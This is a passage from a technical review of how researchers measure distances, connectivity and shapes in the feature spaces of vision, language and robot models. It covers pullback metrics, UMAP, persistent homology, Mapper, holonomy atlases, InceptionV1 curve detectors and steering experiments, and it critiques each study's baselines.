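In *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) trained such a substitute. They treat all 257 tokens of an image, each with 768 numbers, as a single point with 197,376 coordinates. The function $f$ consists of the remaining layers and a decoder for a task such as estimating depth.

Storing $G$ would take about 40 billion numbers per image, so the researchers multiply $J$ and its transpose by individual vectors without constructing either matrix. About 140 pairs of these products per image are enough to estimate the 20 directions to which the output is most sensitive and their share of the total sensitivity. The table shows this share, averaged over 50 images. VGGT is a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes.

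| Model and output | Layer | Numbers in the output | Share of sensitivity in 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, depth map | 2 | About 50,000 | 95.6% |
| Depth Anything V2, depth map | 10 | About 50,000 | 96.6% |
| DINOv2, summary token | 10 | 768 | 33.4% |
| VGGT, camera pose | 16 | 9 | About 100% |
| VGGT, point cloud | 8 | 192 | 96.6% |
| VGGT, depth map | 16 | About 50,000 | 76.2% |

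The camera result is guaranteed, because nine output numbers can depend on at most nine directions at any one point. The depth result is more informative, since 20 directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of 50,000 numbers. For DINOv2's summary token, sensitivity was more spread out in later layers, and the share fell from 58% at layer 2 to 33% at layer 10. Each of these figures describes only the space around a single image. The 20 directions can change from image to image, so the whole feature space may have many more that matter.

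The tasks also differed in how much of the image mattered. For DINOv2's summary token at layer 10, a few tokens accounted for most of the sensitivity in the leading directions, while for Depth Anything V2 the sensitivity was spread almost evenly over all tokens. Because the models differed too, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

The table also shows why so many distances are zero. At any point, at least 197,367 independent directions have no first-order effect on the nine numbers of the camera pose. Even a depth map with 50,000 numbers leaves more than 147,000 such directions. Two very different feature maps can therefore be at distance zero for a given decoder.

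Bond and colleagues then used a learned distance to search for images with similar depth maps. They multiplied the difference between two images' features at each token by a learned weight, added up the results and projected the sum onto a smaller set of learned directions. They trained this distance on pairs of images to match the difference between their depth maps, and trained the token weights to match the sensitivities from the Jacobian. On DINOv2 features from layer 10, the learned distance's ranking of ImageNet photographs correlated at 0.78 with the depth decoder's ranking, compared with 0.22 for Euclidean distance and 0.21 for cosine. On indoor scenes from the NYU-Depth-V2 dataset, the correlation fell to 0.46, compared with 0.34 for cosine.

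Only the learned distance was trained on the quantity that the test measured, which gave it an advantage over the other two. A second learned distance, trained on the same pairs but without the Jacobian, would show how much the pullback geometry contributes. Adding up the tokens also loses information that the depth decoder uses. If two tokens with equal weights swap contents, the changes cancel and the distance is zero, although the depth map would probably change.

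The learned distance also only approximates a true distance. The researchers measure the length of a straight line from its two endpoints, the method that reached only 0.56 in the language-model test. The result can violate the triangle inequality, so the direct route from A to C may come out longer than the route through B. This does little harm in a search, but a map of the feature space would need distances that are consistent with each other. The learned distance does take little compute, because it uses the features without running the decoder.

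### Matching the spaces of different models

Distances also let researchers compare feature spaces whose coordinates have nothing in common. They can choose a set of anchor images and describe every other image by its distances to those anchors. If two models arrange images in the same way, an image will have similar lists of distances in both, even if one model uses 768 coordinates and the other 2,048.

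Earlier work used cosine similarity for the lists. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use pullback distances instead. For each image and anchor, they do the following:

1. Draw a straight line between the two activations and divide it into equal steps.
2. Run the activation at each step through a decoder.
3. Add up the distances between successive outputs.

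In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, this straight-line shortcut ranked pairs of images by distance almost exactly as the true shortest paths did. With eight steps, the correlation was at least 0.99. This comparison was not made in a large vision transformer, where finding the true paths would be much harder.

The main experiments used ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2, with two kinds of decoder. A class decoder predicts the image's label, while an instance decoder learns to tell every training image apart. The first test was to find the same image in another model's space. Its score is the average of 1 divided by the correct image's rank, so it would be 0.5 if the correct image always ranked second. The second test trained a classifier on one model's lists and measured its accuracy on another model's lists.

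| Dataset | Same image: cosine | Class decoder | Instance decoder | Accuracy: cosine | Class decoder | Instance decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 55% | 50% | 48% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 53% | 60% | 56% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 38% | 59% | 42% |

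The instance decoder was best at finding the same image on all five datasets. The class decoder gave the most accurate classifiers on four of them, and cosine gave the most accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the class decoder was the best of the three for classification but the worst for finding the same image. This makes sense because a decoder with ten classes gives similar outputs for all pictures of frogs and so places them close together.

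The matches are good evidence that these models contain similar information about images, but weaker evidence that their feature spaces have the same shape. Yu and colleagues trained a decoder on each model with the same targets, which by itself makes the outputs more alike. Applying the same procedure to networks with random weights would show how much agreement the decoders produce without a shared geometry.

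They also warn that straight lines become less accurate where the space is strongly curved, typically far from the data. They suggest using a neighbour graph to keep paths close to real activations. This would combine the two kinds of distance, with the graph determining which paths are possible and the pullback metric determining their lengths.

### One geometry or one for each use

If the distance between two images depends on the decoder, it's unclear whether a feature space has a geometry of its own. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* argues that activations have no canonical metric, and that choosing one means choosing an output whose geometry we already trust.

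The choice of distance measure can matter a great deal. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) followed paths through the space of codes from which an image generator makes pictures, looking for small changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. They argue that distances based on pixels or an ordinary classifier's features tend to produce changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Distances based on a network trained to resist such changes gave smooth, recognisable transitions. In other cases the choice hardly matters. When Bond and colleagues changed how they measured differences in camera rotation and position, the ranking of tokens by importance stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.995.

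Wurgaft and colleagues provide the best evidence for a single geometry. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted one curve to the activations and another to the output probabilities for days, months, letters and ages. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.89 to 0.999, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.36 to 0.89. The researchers also searched for paths through the activations that would make the output probabilities follow the output curve. These paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, but they matched it only partially ($R^2$ of 0.77 for days and 0.47 for ages).

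But the researchers asked about one concept at a time and considered only the outputs that answered the question. The curves also passed through the average activation for each answer, and averaging removes most of the variation that another task might use. The researchers found a similar match in their small model of a car in a valley, the only vision example, but they calculated its "output" from distances between activations, so some agreement was inevitable.

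Two tasks can give different distances between the same activations. Suppose an edge at angle $\theta$ has the activation $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so that edge orientations form a ring. A decoder that outputs both coordinates preserves the ring. If a decoder outputs only the first, the ring collapses into a line segment under the resulting metric, and the edges at 90° and 270° are at distance zero because moving vertically between them doesn't change the output. If paths have to stay on the ring, though, the same two edges are 2 apart, because the output has to move from 0 to 1 or −1 and back.

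A feature space has one set of occupied points but can have many distances, so anyone making a claim about distance in DINOv2 should specify the output used to measure it and whether paths may leave the data. Bond and colleagues have not tested whether token weights learned for one decoder work for another. To test directly how much the distances differ in practice, researchers could keep DINOv2's features fixed and calculate the distances between the same few thousand images using decoders for depth, segmentation and classification, as well as a neighbour graph. If the resulting distance rankings agreed much more closely than those from decoders with random weights, it would be reasonable to speak of one geometry for those tasks.

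## Mapping which regions connect

Two activations can be far apart yet belong to one continuous region, or close together but separated by an empty gap. So even when researchers trust their distance measure, they still have to find out which regions of a feature space connect, where they branch, and whether any path forms a loop.

### What a UMAP picture preserves

The usual evidence of which regions connect is a scatter plot from UMAP, which compresses activations to two dimensions. UMAP first links each activation to its nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives closer neighbours more weight. It measures distance relative to the local spacing, so links in a sparse region can weigh as much as links in a dense one. It then arranges the points in the plot by pulling linked points together and pushing other pairs apart.

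Suppose rabbit patches form one group and grass patches another, and every patch's 15 nearest neighbours lie in its own group. Moving the groups from 10 units apart to 1,000 changes none of the links or weights in UMAP's neighbour graph. UMAP therefore lays out the same graph in both cases, and the gap on the page depends on the repulsion, the starting positions and chance. The size of a group on the page is also a poor guide to how widely its activations spread.

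The older method t-SNE has a similar weakness. Khourashahi, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* that the t-SNE objective barely penalises placing distant points close together. They warn that both methods can merge separate pieces or split a connected one, depending on the settings. For example, a ring with one thinly sampled stretch may appear as an arc.

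Some methods, such as NLMCD, find concept clusters after running UMAP. A cluster found this way is reasonable evidence that its members are neighbours in the original space, but a gap between two clusters is weak evidence that the original space is empty there. Researchers can check whether the gap is real by using the full activations to compare the shortest distances across it with the usual distance between neighbours inside each cluster.

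### Growing balls around points

Persistent homology looks for components and loops without compressing the activations first. It places a ball of radius $r$ around every point and increases $r$ from zero. It links two points when their balls touch, and fills in a triangle when all three of its corners are linked. The method records the radii at which components merge and at which each loop appears and closes. The persistence of a component or loop is the difference between the radii at which it appears and disappears.

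Take eight activations spaced evenly around a ring of radius 1, like the eight edge detectors:

- At $r = 0.38$, each point links to its two neighbours. The eight components become one, and a loop appears.
- At $r = 0.71$, points two steps apart link as well. The new triangles thicken the band but leave the middle open.
- At $r = 0.92$, points three steps apart link. Triangles now cover the centre, and the loop closes with a persistence of 0.54.

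Eight points on a straight line with the same spacing also merge from eight components into one at $r = 0.38$, but no loop ever appears. The ring and the line have the same number of components at every $r$, so counting components alone cannot tell them apart.

Real points are less regular. In a seven-point example from Khourashahi and colleagues, the first two merges happen at 6.7 and 7.3. Two loops are present at 10.6, and they close at 12.1 and 14.5. Researchers usually treat long-lived features as structure and short-lived ones as noise, but the procedure doesn't determine whether a loop that lasts from 10.6 to 12.1 is long-lived. Random points also produce some loops, so the longest-lived ones have to be compared with those from featureless noise of the same size and covariance.

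Finding loops also takes much more computation than finding components, because loops depend on triangles as well as pairs. With 200 points there are 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million possible triangles, and with 2,000 points there are 1.3 billion possible triangles.

### Components in a vision transformer

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, apply persistent homology to trained classifiers but track only connected components. Their main model is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer fine-tuned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They also test ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. For the vision models, they use 20 images from each class and measure cosine distance between activations. They choose the radius at which the components best match the class labels.

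The transformer's first layer had 199 components, with almost every image in its own. The last layer had 33. The share of images that belonged to their class's largest component rose from 0.05 to 0.87, with most of the increase between the tenth layer (0.23) and the eleventh (0.77). ResNet-50, which was less accurate, separated its classes less clearly.

Corrupting the images split the classes into more components, with little mixing between classes. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of components in the last layer rose from 33 to 128 and the share in the largest component fell to 0.37, but about 95% of images were in a component dominated by their own class. Compressing the network's weights to 8 bits had a similar but milder effect. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, and the share in the largest component fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

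Athreya and Rosen leave out loops because they want to know how a network separates its classes, while a loop would describe the shape of a single class, such as whether its activations lie on a ring. They also say they haven't seen a case where loops helped to interpret a classifier. This restriction is sensible for their question, but it removes the part of persistent homology that could distinguish a ring of edge orientations from a line.

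Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that, without loops, the method finds the same merges as single-linkage clustering, an old technique that repeatedly joins the two closest groups. A well-known weakness of single linkage is that a thin chain of stray points can join two otherwise separate groups.

After Athreya and Rosen removed small components, nine or ten remained in each of ten samples of images, close to the number of classes, which was ten. This match is also not fully independent of the labels, because the network had been trained to separate those classes and they used the labels to help choose the radius. DINOv2 has no such labels, and for that situation Athreya and Rosen suggest looking for the largest gap in persistence.

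The raw number of components also depends on how many images are sampled, so it is not a property of the model. The last layer had 23 components with 250 images, 138 with 500 and 464 with 2,000. Athreya and Rosen attribute this to isolated images that form components of their own, which they filter out of their diagrams. A claim about how many separate regions a layer has therefore needs to include the sample size, the radius and the minimum size for a component to be counted.

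### Mapper graphs

Mapper summarises a cloud of points as a graph that can show branches and loops as well as separate pieces. It has four steps:

1. **Filter.** Give every activation a number, such as its length or its distance from a chosen point.
2. **Cover.** Divide the range of that number into overlapping intervals.
3. **Cluster.** Within each interval, group the activations that lie close together in the full space. Each group becomes a node.
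4. **Connect.** Link two nodes if they share any activations, which the overlap between intervals makes possible.

For a ring of radius 1, the filter can be the horizontal coordinate, with intervals −1 to −0.3, −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.3 to 1. Each outer interval contains one arc, and the middle interval contains two, at the top and the bottom. Each arc becomes a node, and the points that arcs share link the four nodes into a closed loop.

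A different filter can hide the loop. If the filter is the length of the activation, every point on a centred ring has the value 1, so all the points fall in the same intervals and the graph has no loop. The intervals and the clustering rule also affect the graph. If the clustering radius is large enough to join the top and bottom arcs, the ring becomes a chain of three nodes.

Bailey (2026), in *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems*, concludes that a Mapper graph always reflects the analyst's choices as well as the data. Persistent homology also depends on choices, chiefly how the analyst measures closeness, but it does not need a filter or intervals. Khourashahi and colleagues combine the two methods, using persistent homology to find where the prominent loops are and then giving Mapper narrower intervals there. Their default filter is the distance from a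 starting point along a neighbour graph. This filter would recover the ring, because the two paths around it separate at the start and meet again on the far side.

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses Mapper to compare two sets of representations of the same inputs. The software draws the two Mapper graphs side by side, places nodes that share inputs in similar positions, and searches for matching regions. Its vision example uses CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs, with one graph for the image vectors and another for the caption vectors. The filter for both graphs is the cosine distance between each image and its caption, divided into 50 intervals that overlap by half.

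Both graphs look like chains, which Yan and colleagues describe as a similar global structure. Much of this similarity comes from the method. The filter gives an image and its caption the same number, so each interval holds the same pairs in both graphs. Cutting any point cloud into a sequence of overlapping slices also tends to produce a chain.

The local differences between the image and caption graphs are more informative. Among 24 matched regions, eight corresponded one to one, while in other cases, a region in one graph matched several in the other. In one case, the photographs showed women, fire hydrants, or both. The image graph grouped pictures of both with pictures of women, while the caption graph grouped them with the hydrants. This could plausibly reflect a difference in how CLIP represents pictures and sentences, but Yan and colleagues do not report testing whether it persists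 when the filter or intervals change.

The drawings are also easy to misread, like UMAP plots. One of the five researchers who tried the software at first assumed that nearby nodes were similar clusters. But the layout algorithm sets the nodes' positions, and only the links show which clusters share activations.

### Atlases of local coordinates

An atlas of the Earth covers the globe with flat maps that overlap at the edges. Researchers can describe a curved feature space in the same way:

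1. Divide the activations into clusters.
2. Run PCA on each cluster and use its leading components as local coordinates.
3. For two neighbouring clusters, take the activations near their border, write them in both sets of coordinates, and find the rotation that best converts one set into the other.
4. Follow these conversions around a closed loop of clusters and check whether the final coordinates match the starting ones.

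A mismatch in the last step indicates curvature or twisting, which is different from a hole. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back up to the pole without turning the arrow, it arrives pointing 90° away from its original direction, even though every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point. A loop around a cylinder cannot shrink to a point, yet an arrow carried around it returns unchanged. To find holes, researchers have to look at which clusters overlap, much as Curto and Itskov did with place cells.

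The fullest attempt at this mapping, *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026), studies language models. It divides about 200,000 activations from the middle of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters, each with 32 local coordinates. It then compares each fitted rotation between two clusters with one calculated from their axes alone, and multiplies the discrepancies around 84 loops. A score of 0 means no mismatch, and unrelated rotations score about 1. The average was 0.554 in Llama, equivalent to a turn of about 46° in every direction. It was 0.690 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 in Gemma 2 2B.

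When Javidnia replaced the PCA axes with random ones, the average for Llama rose to 1.002. This shows that the coordinates of neighbouring clusters fit together better than arbitrary ones would, but it does not show that the space is curved. Even in a flat cloud, uneven variance can make the fitted rotation differ from the one calculated from the axes, so Gaussian noise with the same covariance would be a more useful baseline. Estimation error also contributes. Keeping only the most reliable conversions lowered the average to 0.456, though it left just 17 loops.

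Multiplying the discrepancies around a loop also mixes coordinate systems, because each discrepancy is a rotation in the coordinates of the cluster where that step begins. As a result, reversing one PCA axis, whose sign is arbitrary, can change a loop's score. Multiplying the fitted rotations themselves would avoid this.

The atlas is not good evidence about which regions connect, either. Javidnia counts an activation as lying between two clusters if their centres are the two nearest to it. Activations can meet this condition even when there is an empty gap between the clusters, because every activation in one cluster may have the other's centre as its second nearest. He does not claim to have found holes, and says the mismatches do not prove any non-trivial topology.

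No one appears to have published an atlas of this kind for a vision model. The nearest equivalent is *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), which studies a small network for handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR photographs. Its method moves an input image around a small circle in 12 steps, aligns the nearby activations at each step and multiplies the rotations. The resulting mismatch can range from 0 to 1, and most of the reported values lie between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. In one test, a circle of zero size gave a mismatch of $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

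These values are probably rounding error. As the paper defines the alignment, the two sets of activations at each step are the same set with the same centre, so the best rotation is no rotation, whatever the network. Unless the code does something different, the method cannot detect curvature. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe the measure as local and say it is not evidence of topology in the data.

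### Noise, dimension and sample size

All these methods start by finding which activations are close together, and in hundreds of dimensions a little noise can distort the result. For example, without noise, the loop in a densely sampled ring of radius 1 in a 768-dimensional space appears almost immediately and closes at $r = 0.87$. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate moves each point by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 1.39$, further than the ring's radius. Neighbours on the ring end up about 1.96 apart, so the loop appears only at around $r = 0.98$ and closes at around 1.31, which reduces its persistence from 0.87 to about 0.33.

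*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) shows that ordinary persistent homology and its existing refinements fail to find the correct topology under such conditions. Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance partly because straight-line distances become hard to tell apart in high dimensions. But for vectors of equal length, cosine and straight-line distance rank pairs identically, so switching to cosine would not help recover the ring.

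Damrich and colleagues had more success with distances that account for many routes through a neighbour graph. One of them, effective resistance, treats every link as an electrical resistor. Two points are close if many short routes connect them, so a single stray link affects this distance less than it affects the shortest-path distance. With these distances, persistent homology recovered the correct topology despite the noise and found the loop of the cell cycle in gene-expression data. A natural next step would be to try them on DINOv2's activations.

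Even with better distances, mapping connections requires enough images. Placing a point every 0.1 units around a ring of radius 1 takes 63 points. Covering every sum of one point from each of two such rings takes about 4,000, and with three rings it takes about 250,000. Real images don't cover the combinations evenly, so even more are needed, but computing loops is already difficult with a few thousand points.

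Mapping one concept at a time is more practical. A block from a block-sparse featurizer has only a few coordinates, which removes most of the noise, and a hundred or so well-spread activations could be enough to show whether they form a ring. The result depends on the featurizer having kept the whole concept in one block, because a ring can look like a line if the block leaves out one of its dimensions.

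## Testing a claimed shape with controlled images and interventions

A ring in a plot of activations could come from the model, from the featurizer, or from whichever photographs the researcher happened to use. Four tests help to separate these explanations, and they work best in this order:

1. Vary one known factor. Draw or render images in which nothing else changes, and record the path the activations take.
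2. Compare the path with a null baseline, by running the same analysis on data that lack the claimed structure.
3. Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and other models, since a featurizer's starting weights alone can change much of what it finds.
4. Move activations along the path and watch the model's output.

Only the last test shows whether later layers use the shape, but a researcher needs to know the path before following it. Nobody appears to have reported all four tests for a single shape in InceptionV1 or a DINO model.

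### Curves in InceptionV1

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 come closest. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) describes them as a family of neurons that each respond most strongly to curves at one orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested the neurons on synthetic curves and plotted each neuron's response against the curve's angle, which gives its tuning curve. Together, the neurons responded to every orientation, but there were gaps between their preferred angles.

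In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on the part of the layer where these neurons are concentrated and tested its features with the same kind of synthetic curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others filled the gaps. Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples rather than a systematic count.

One of those examples shows how much the number of detectors depends on the method. A neuron in this layer responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, the feature for both weakened and the other two grew stronger.

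Fel and colleagues then applied a block-sparse featurizer, whose atoms switch on in groups. A single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every angle, so the neurons and the SAE features had each covered parts of one continuous path. To describe its shape, the researchers split the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{k \ge 1} \left(a_k \cos k\theta + b_k \sin k\theta\right),$$

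where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are vectors. As the curve turns through 360°, the first mode traces a loop once, the second traces its loop twice, and so on. A flat ring has only the first mode.

The table gives each mode's share of the variance. The last two rows are the null baseline, for which Fel and colleagues kept only the first mode of the block's input and either added nothing or added noise with as much variance as they had removed.

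| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The trained block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Flat ring passed through the block | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat ring plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The higher modes therefore come from InceptionV1. A block that is active at every angle acts as a fixed linear map, which can strengthen or weaken a mode but can't create one. The raw response also contains more of the second and third modes than the block does.

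The meaning of the higher modes is less clear. Fel and colleagues' plain-language account describes them as symmetries the model has learned, but they also appear whenever detectors respond to a limited range of angles. For example, a detector that fires as $\max(0, \cos\theta)$ has 84% of its variance in the first mode and 15% in the second. The noise baseline can't rule out this explanation, because its noise is independent from one angle to the next, so its variance is spread over 900 modes. Artificial detectors with smooth tuning curves of realistic width would be a stricter baseline.

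The second mode could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180°, an observation that Fel and colleagues trace to *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). This mode has the same value at $\theta$ and $\theta + 180°$, so a neuron that depends mainly on it responds equally to both curves. The explanation is partly true by definition, since any response that repeats after 180° contains only even modes. The new part is that these neurons and ordinary curve detectors can belong to one structure. Gorton's neuron with two preferred orientations may be another example if those orientations are 180° apart, though Gorton suspected that the neuron combined two unrelated features.

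The higher modes also affect two measurements discussed earlier. On a flat ring, the straight-line distance between curves 60° apart is half the distance between opposite curves. With the block's shares, and assuming each mode traces a circle, it is about 80% of that distance. The stable rank would be about 3.4, even though a single angle specifies every point on the path. DINOv3's average stable rank of about three could therefore include many concepts that vary in only one way.

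This is the best-supported shape in a vision model, but the result covers only one block in one layer. For their null baseline, Fel and colleagues changed the block's input rather than training a new block on noise. They don't report repeating the analysis with other seeds or moving activations along the path to see how InceptionV1's predictions change.

### Lighting in DINOv3

Curve orientation was a known feature of InceptionV1 before anyone trained a block on it. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues used controlled images to search for features that weren't already known. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, and moved the sun around each one at 15° to 90° above the horizon. They then ranked the blocks by how consistently their contributions varied with the lighting.

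Two blocks stood out, one for the amount of sunlight reaching the object and one for cast shadow. Both were active on all twelve objects. As the sun circled at each height, the norm of the first block rose and fell with the true brightness. Because the renderer changed only the light, this is good evidence that the first block responds to lighting rather than to a particular kind of object.

The evidence for a lighting manifold is weaker. The block's norm is a single number, and a one-dimensional SAE atom could track brightness just as well. The claim about shape rests on the block's internal coordinates, which Fel and colleagues show as colours laid over the images. They don't report whether the coordinates trace a closed loop as the sun returns to its starting direction. They write that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they report no SAE comparison on these renders.

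The researchers also used the same twelve objects to choose the blocks and to check them, and they compared the curves by eye. With thousands of blocks to choose from, some will follow almost any smooth change fairly well. Choosing blocks on six objects and measuring the match on the other six would solve this. Painting the objects lighter or darker under a fixed sun would show whether the first block represents illumination or just bright pixels.

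### Steering image generation in SDXL

The third experiment tests whether changing a block changes what the model produces. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is a text-to-image model that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Fel and colleagues trained blocks of 16 dimensions on one of its layers and looked for blocks that matched recognisable concepts. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and ran four steps while holding the pretzel block at a value chosen from real activations. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

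To explore more systematically, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of points that bends to follow a cloud of data. They set the block to each grid point in turn and generated one image per point, for hats, men and cups of coffee. Neighbouring points tended to give similar images. On the hat grid, the angle of the brim and the shape of the crown changed gradually, but neither axis had a clear meaning.

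These results show that the block influences which pretzel or hat SDXL draws. The prompt already specified the object, so the results don't show that the block makes SDXL draw a pretzel in the first place.

The images also don't show that the curved shape matters, and they come without a score for their quality or for how smoothly they change. Fel and colleagues argue that staying within the dense part of a block keeps generation on course, but they don't compare the grid with straight lines through the same block or with a random subspace of the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curved path with straight lines in Llama and found that the curved path did better. The same comparison in SDXL could have people rate the image sequences without knowing which path produced each one.

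### One factor at a time in robot models

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), from October, applies a fuller set of tests. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. The main model studied, MolmoBot, has two parts. One receives only images and text, and the other, the action expert, also receives the robot's joint angles and generates the commands.

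The researchers define the geometry of a concept $i$ as the path of average activations when only that concept changes:

$$\varphi_i(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid z_i = v,\ \text{all other concepts fixed at } c\right].$$

They worked in a simulator, so they could turn the wrist or move an object while leaving everything else in place. They also separated things that normally happen together. To study contact, for instance, they moved the object into the gripper too early or out of it during a grasp.

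A linear probe can't replace such a sweep. The researchers give the example of the helix $\varphi(t) = (t, \cos t, \sin t)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate recovers $t$ perfectly, and would do the same if the path were a straight line. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not how the path behaves in the directions the probe ignores.

Rotation is cyclic, but sweeping MolmoBot's wrist through its range, which stops at ±172.8°, traced an open arc in the action expert's activations. The ends of the arc lay far apart, although the two wrist positions differ by only 14°. When the researchers forced the simulated wrist through a full turn, the images returned to their starting state but the action expert's activation did not. The action expert receives the joint angle as a plain number, which keeps growing during the turn. In the part of the model that receives only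 images and text, the activation returned exactly to its starting value because the inputs were identical.

The model seemed to encode the distance from the gripper to the target in two ways, one for distances below 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. The researchers trained a probe on the far range, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed 32 directions. The $R^2$ for far distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, while near distances remained readable at 0.71. Removing the near directions had the opposite effect.

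Two further probes, each trained to ignore changes outside its own range, had a cosine of 0.04. That value is hard to interpret alone, because two copies of the same probe trained on different data had a cosine of only about 0.23. The researchers therefore also trained the two probes on artificial activations with a single distance direction. There the probes had a cosine of 0.95, so the training procedure doesn't create the separation by itself. But the two codes could still be one path that bends at around 15 cm, since a path along a quarter of a circle also ends at right angles to its starting direction.

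Edits to the activations showed why an intervention needs a prediction about the output. The researchers searched for small changes to the activation that would reverse the gripper's open or close command while holding the arm still. About 70% of the variance in these changes lay along one direction, which also separated open from closed states in ordinary runs. Moving the activation along that direction alone reversed the command but disturbed the arm, and reducing the disturbance required moving it along more dimensions.

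For each degree the researchers added to the wrist angle encoded in MolmoBot's activations, the next command rotated the wrist by about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the edit changing the model's estimate of the current angle, which led the command to compensate. When they kept the edit in place, the wrist ended up rotated by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edit, again in the opposite direction. This is evidence that MolmoBot uses the wrist code, but not that the code is an arc. To make the edits, the researchers trained a small network to map activations onto an exact circle, and edits of 20° or 40° are too small to reveal whether the circle closes. They do not report edits to the two distance codes.

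The researchers repeated the analysis in two other models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using recordings from real robots. The gripper, hand position, wrist and distance results reappeared, and the similarities between models were higher than with shuffled labels. The researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from their method, because they chose the directions in every model by fitting the same labels. The real wrist sweep covered only 163°, so it could not have formed a closed loop. The repeats are stronger evidence that these quantities can be read from several models than that their paths have the same shape.

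### Following concepts through training

A shape that belongs to a model should also have a history, since training must produce it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, offer a way to follow many concepts from one checkpoint to the next. They fit a simple region, called a capsule, to the activations for each concept:

- The axis is the average direction of the activations, after scaling each to length 1.
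- The span is the largest cosine distance from any activation to the axis.
- The norm bounds are the shortest and longest activation lengths.

The capsule is a cone with its tip and outer end cut off, and it is quick to compute. Tang and colleagues fitted capsules for 1,000 visual concepts in several vision-language models, using 50 images per concept. On average across all their models and concepts, including textual concepts, a capsule contained 94.3% of new examples of its concept.

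That figure provides almost no evidence about concepts. If 51 samples come from the same source, the chance that a particular one is furthest from the axis is 1 in 51, and the chance that it is the shortest or the longest is 2 in 51. A new sample should therefore fall inside the capsule about $50/51 \times 49/51 \approx 94.2\%$ of the time, whatever the shape of the data. The same calculation gives 97.0% for capsules fitted to 100 images, where Tang and colleagues measured 97.1%. Capsules fitted to random groups of images should score just as high.

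Their second measure, disentanglement, is more informative. It is the fraction of activations inside the capsule that belong to the concept, when half the test images contain it. A score of 0.5 means the capsule doesn't separate the concept from other images at all. Visual concepts scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Even at 0.55, roughly three quarters of the images without the concept also fell inside its capsule.

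Capsules can't reveal most shapes either. A filled cone, a ring around the axis and two separate clumps could all have the same axis, span and norm bounds. Tang and colleagues partly address this by plotting how many samples lie within each distance of the axis. For "stripes" in one layer of CLIP, the plot rose in two steps, which suggests two groups at different distances from the axis.

Tang and colleagues followed the same visual concepts while training a CLIP model from scratch. In its last block, the average span fell from 0.61 to 0.28, which means the cone narrowed from about 67° to 44° on each side of its axis. In the earlier blocks they measured, the cones widened. Most concepts changed by similar amounts, so the whole cloud of activations may have changed shape, with little change specific to individual concepts. Random groups of images would again be a useful baseline.

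Reinforcement learning on visual questions had a much smaller effect on another model, Qwen2-VL. The axes moved mainly in the final layer, by a cosine distance of about 0.026. By comparison, axes fitted to two separate sets of 50 images of the same concept differed by 0.014 on average across the models. Tang and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses and leave repeats with other seeds to future work.

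### From one concept to thousands

Capsule Lens fits a thousand visual concepts, but each one separately. The curve, lighting and SDXL experiments and most of the robot experiments also vary or steer one concept at a time. Testing every combination is impractical, since even ten factors with ten values each would require ten billion images.

Testing concepts separately would be enough if a concept's path were the same whatever else was in the image. The robot study's definition lets the path depend on the context $c$, but its summary of the wrist sweeps subtracts each house's average activation and then pools the 64 simulated houses. Subtracting the average removes the house's effect completely only if the effects of the house and the wrist on the activation add.

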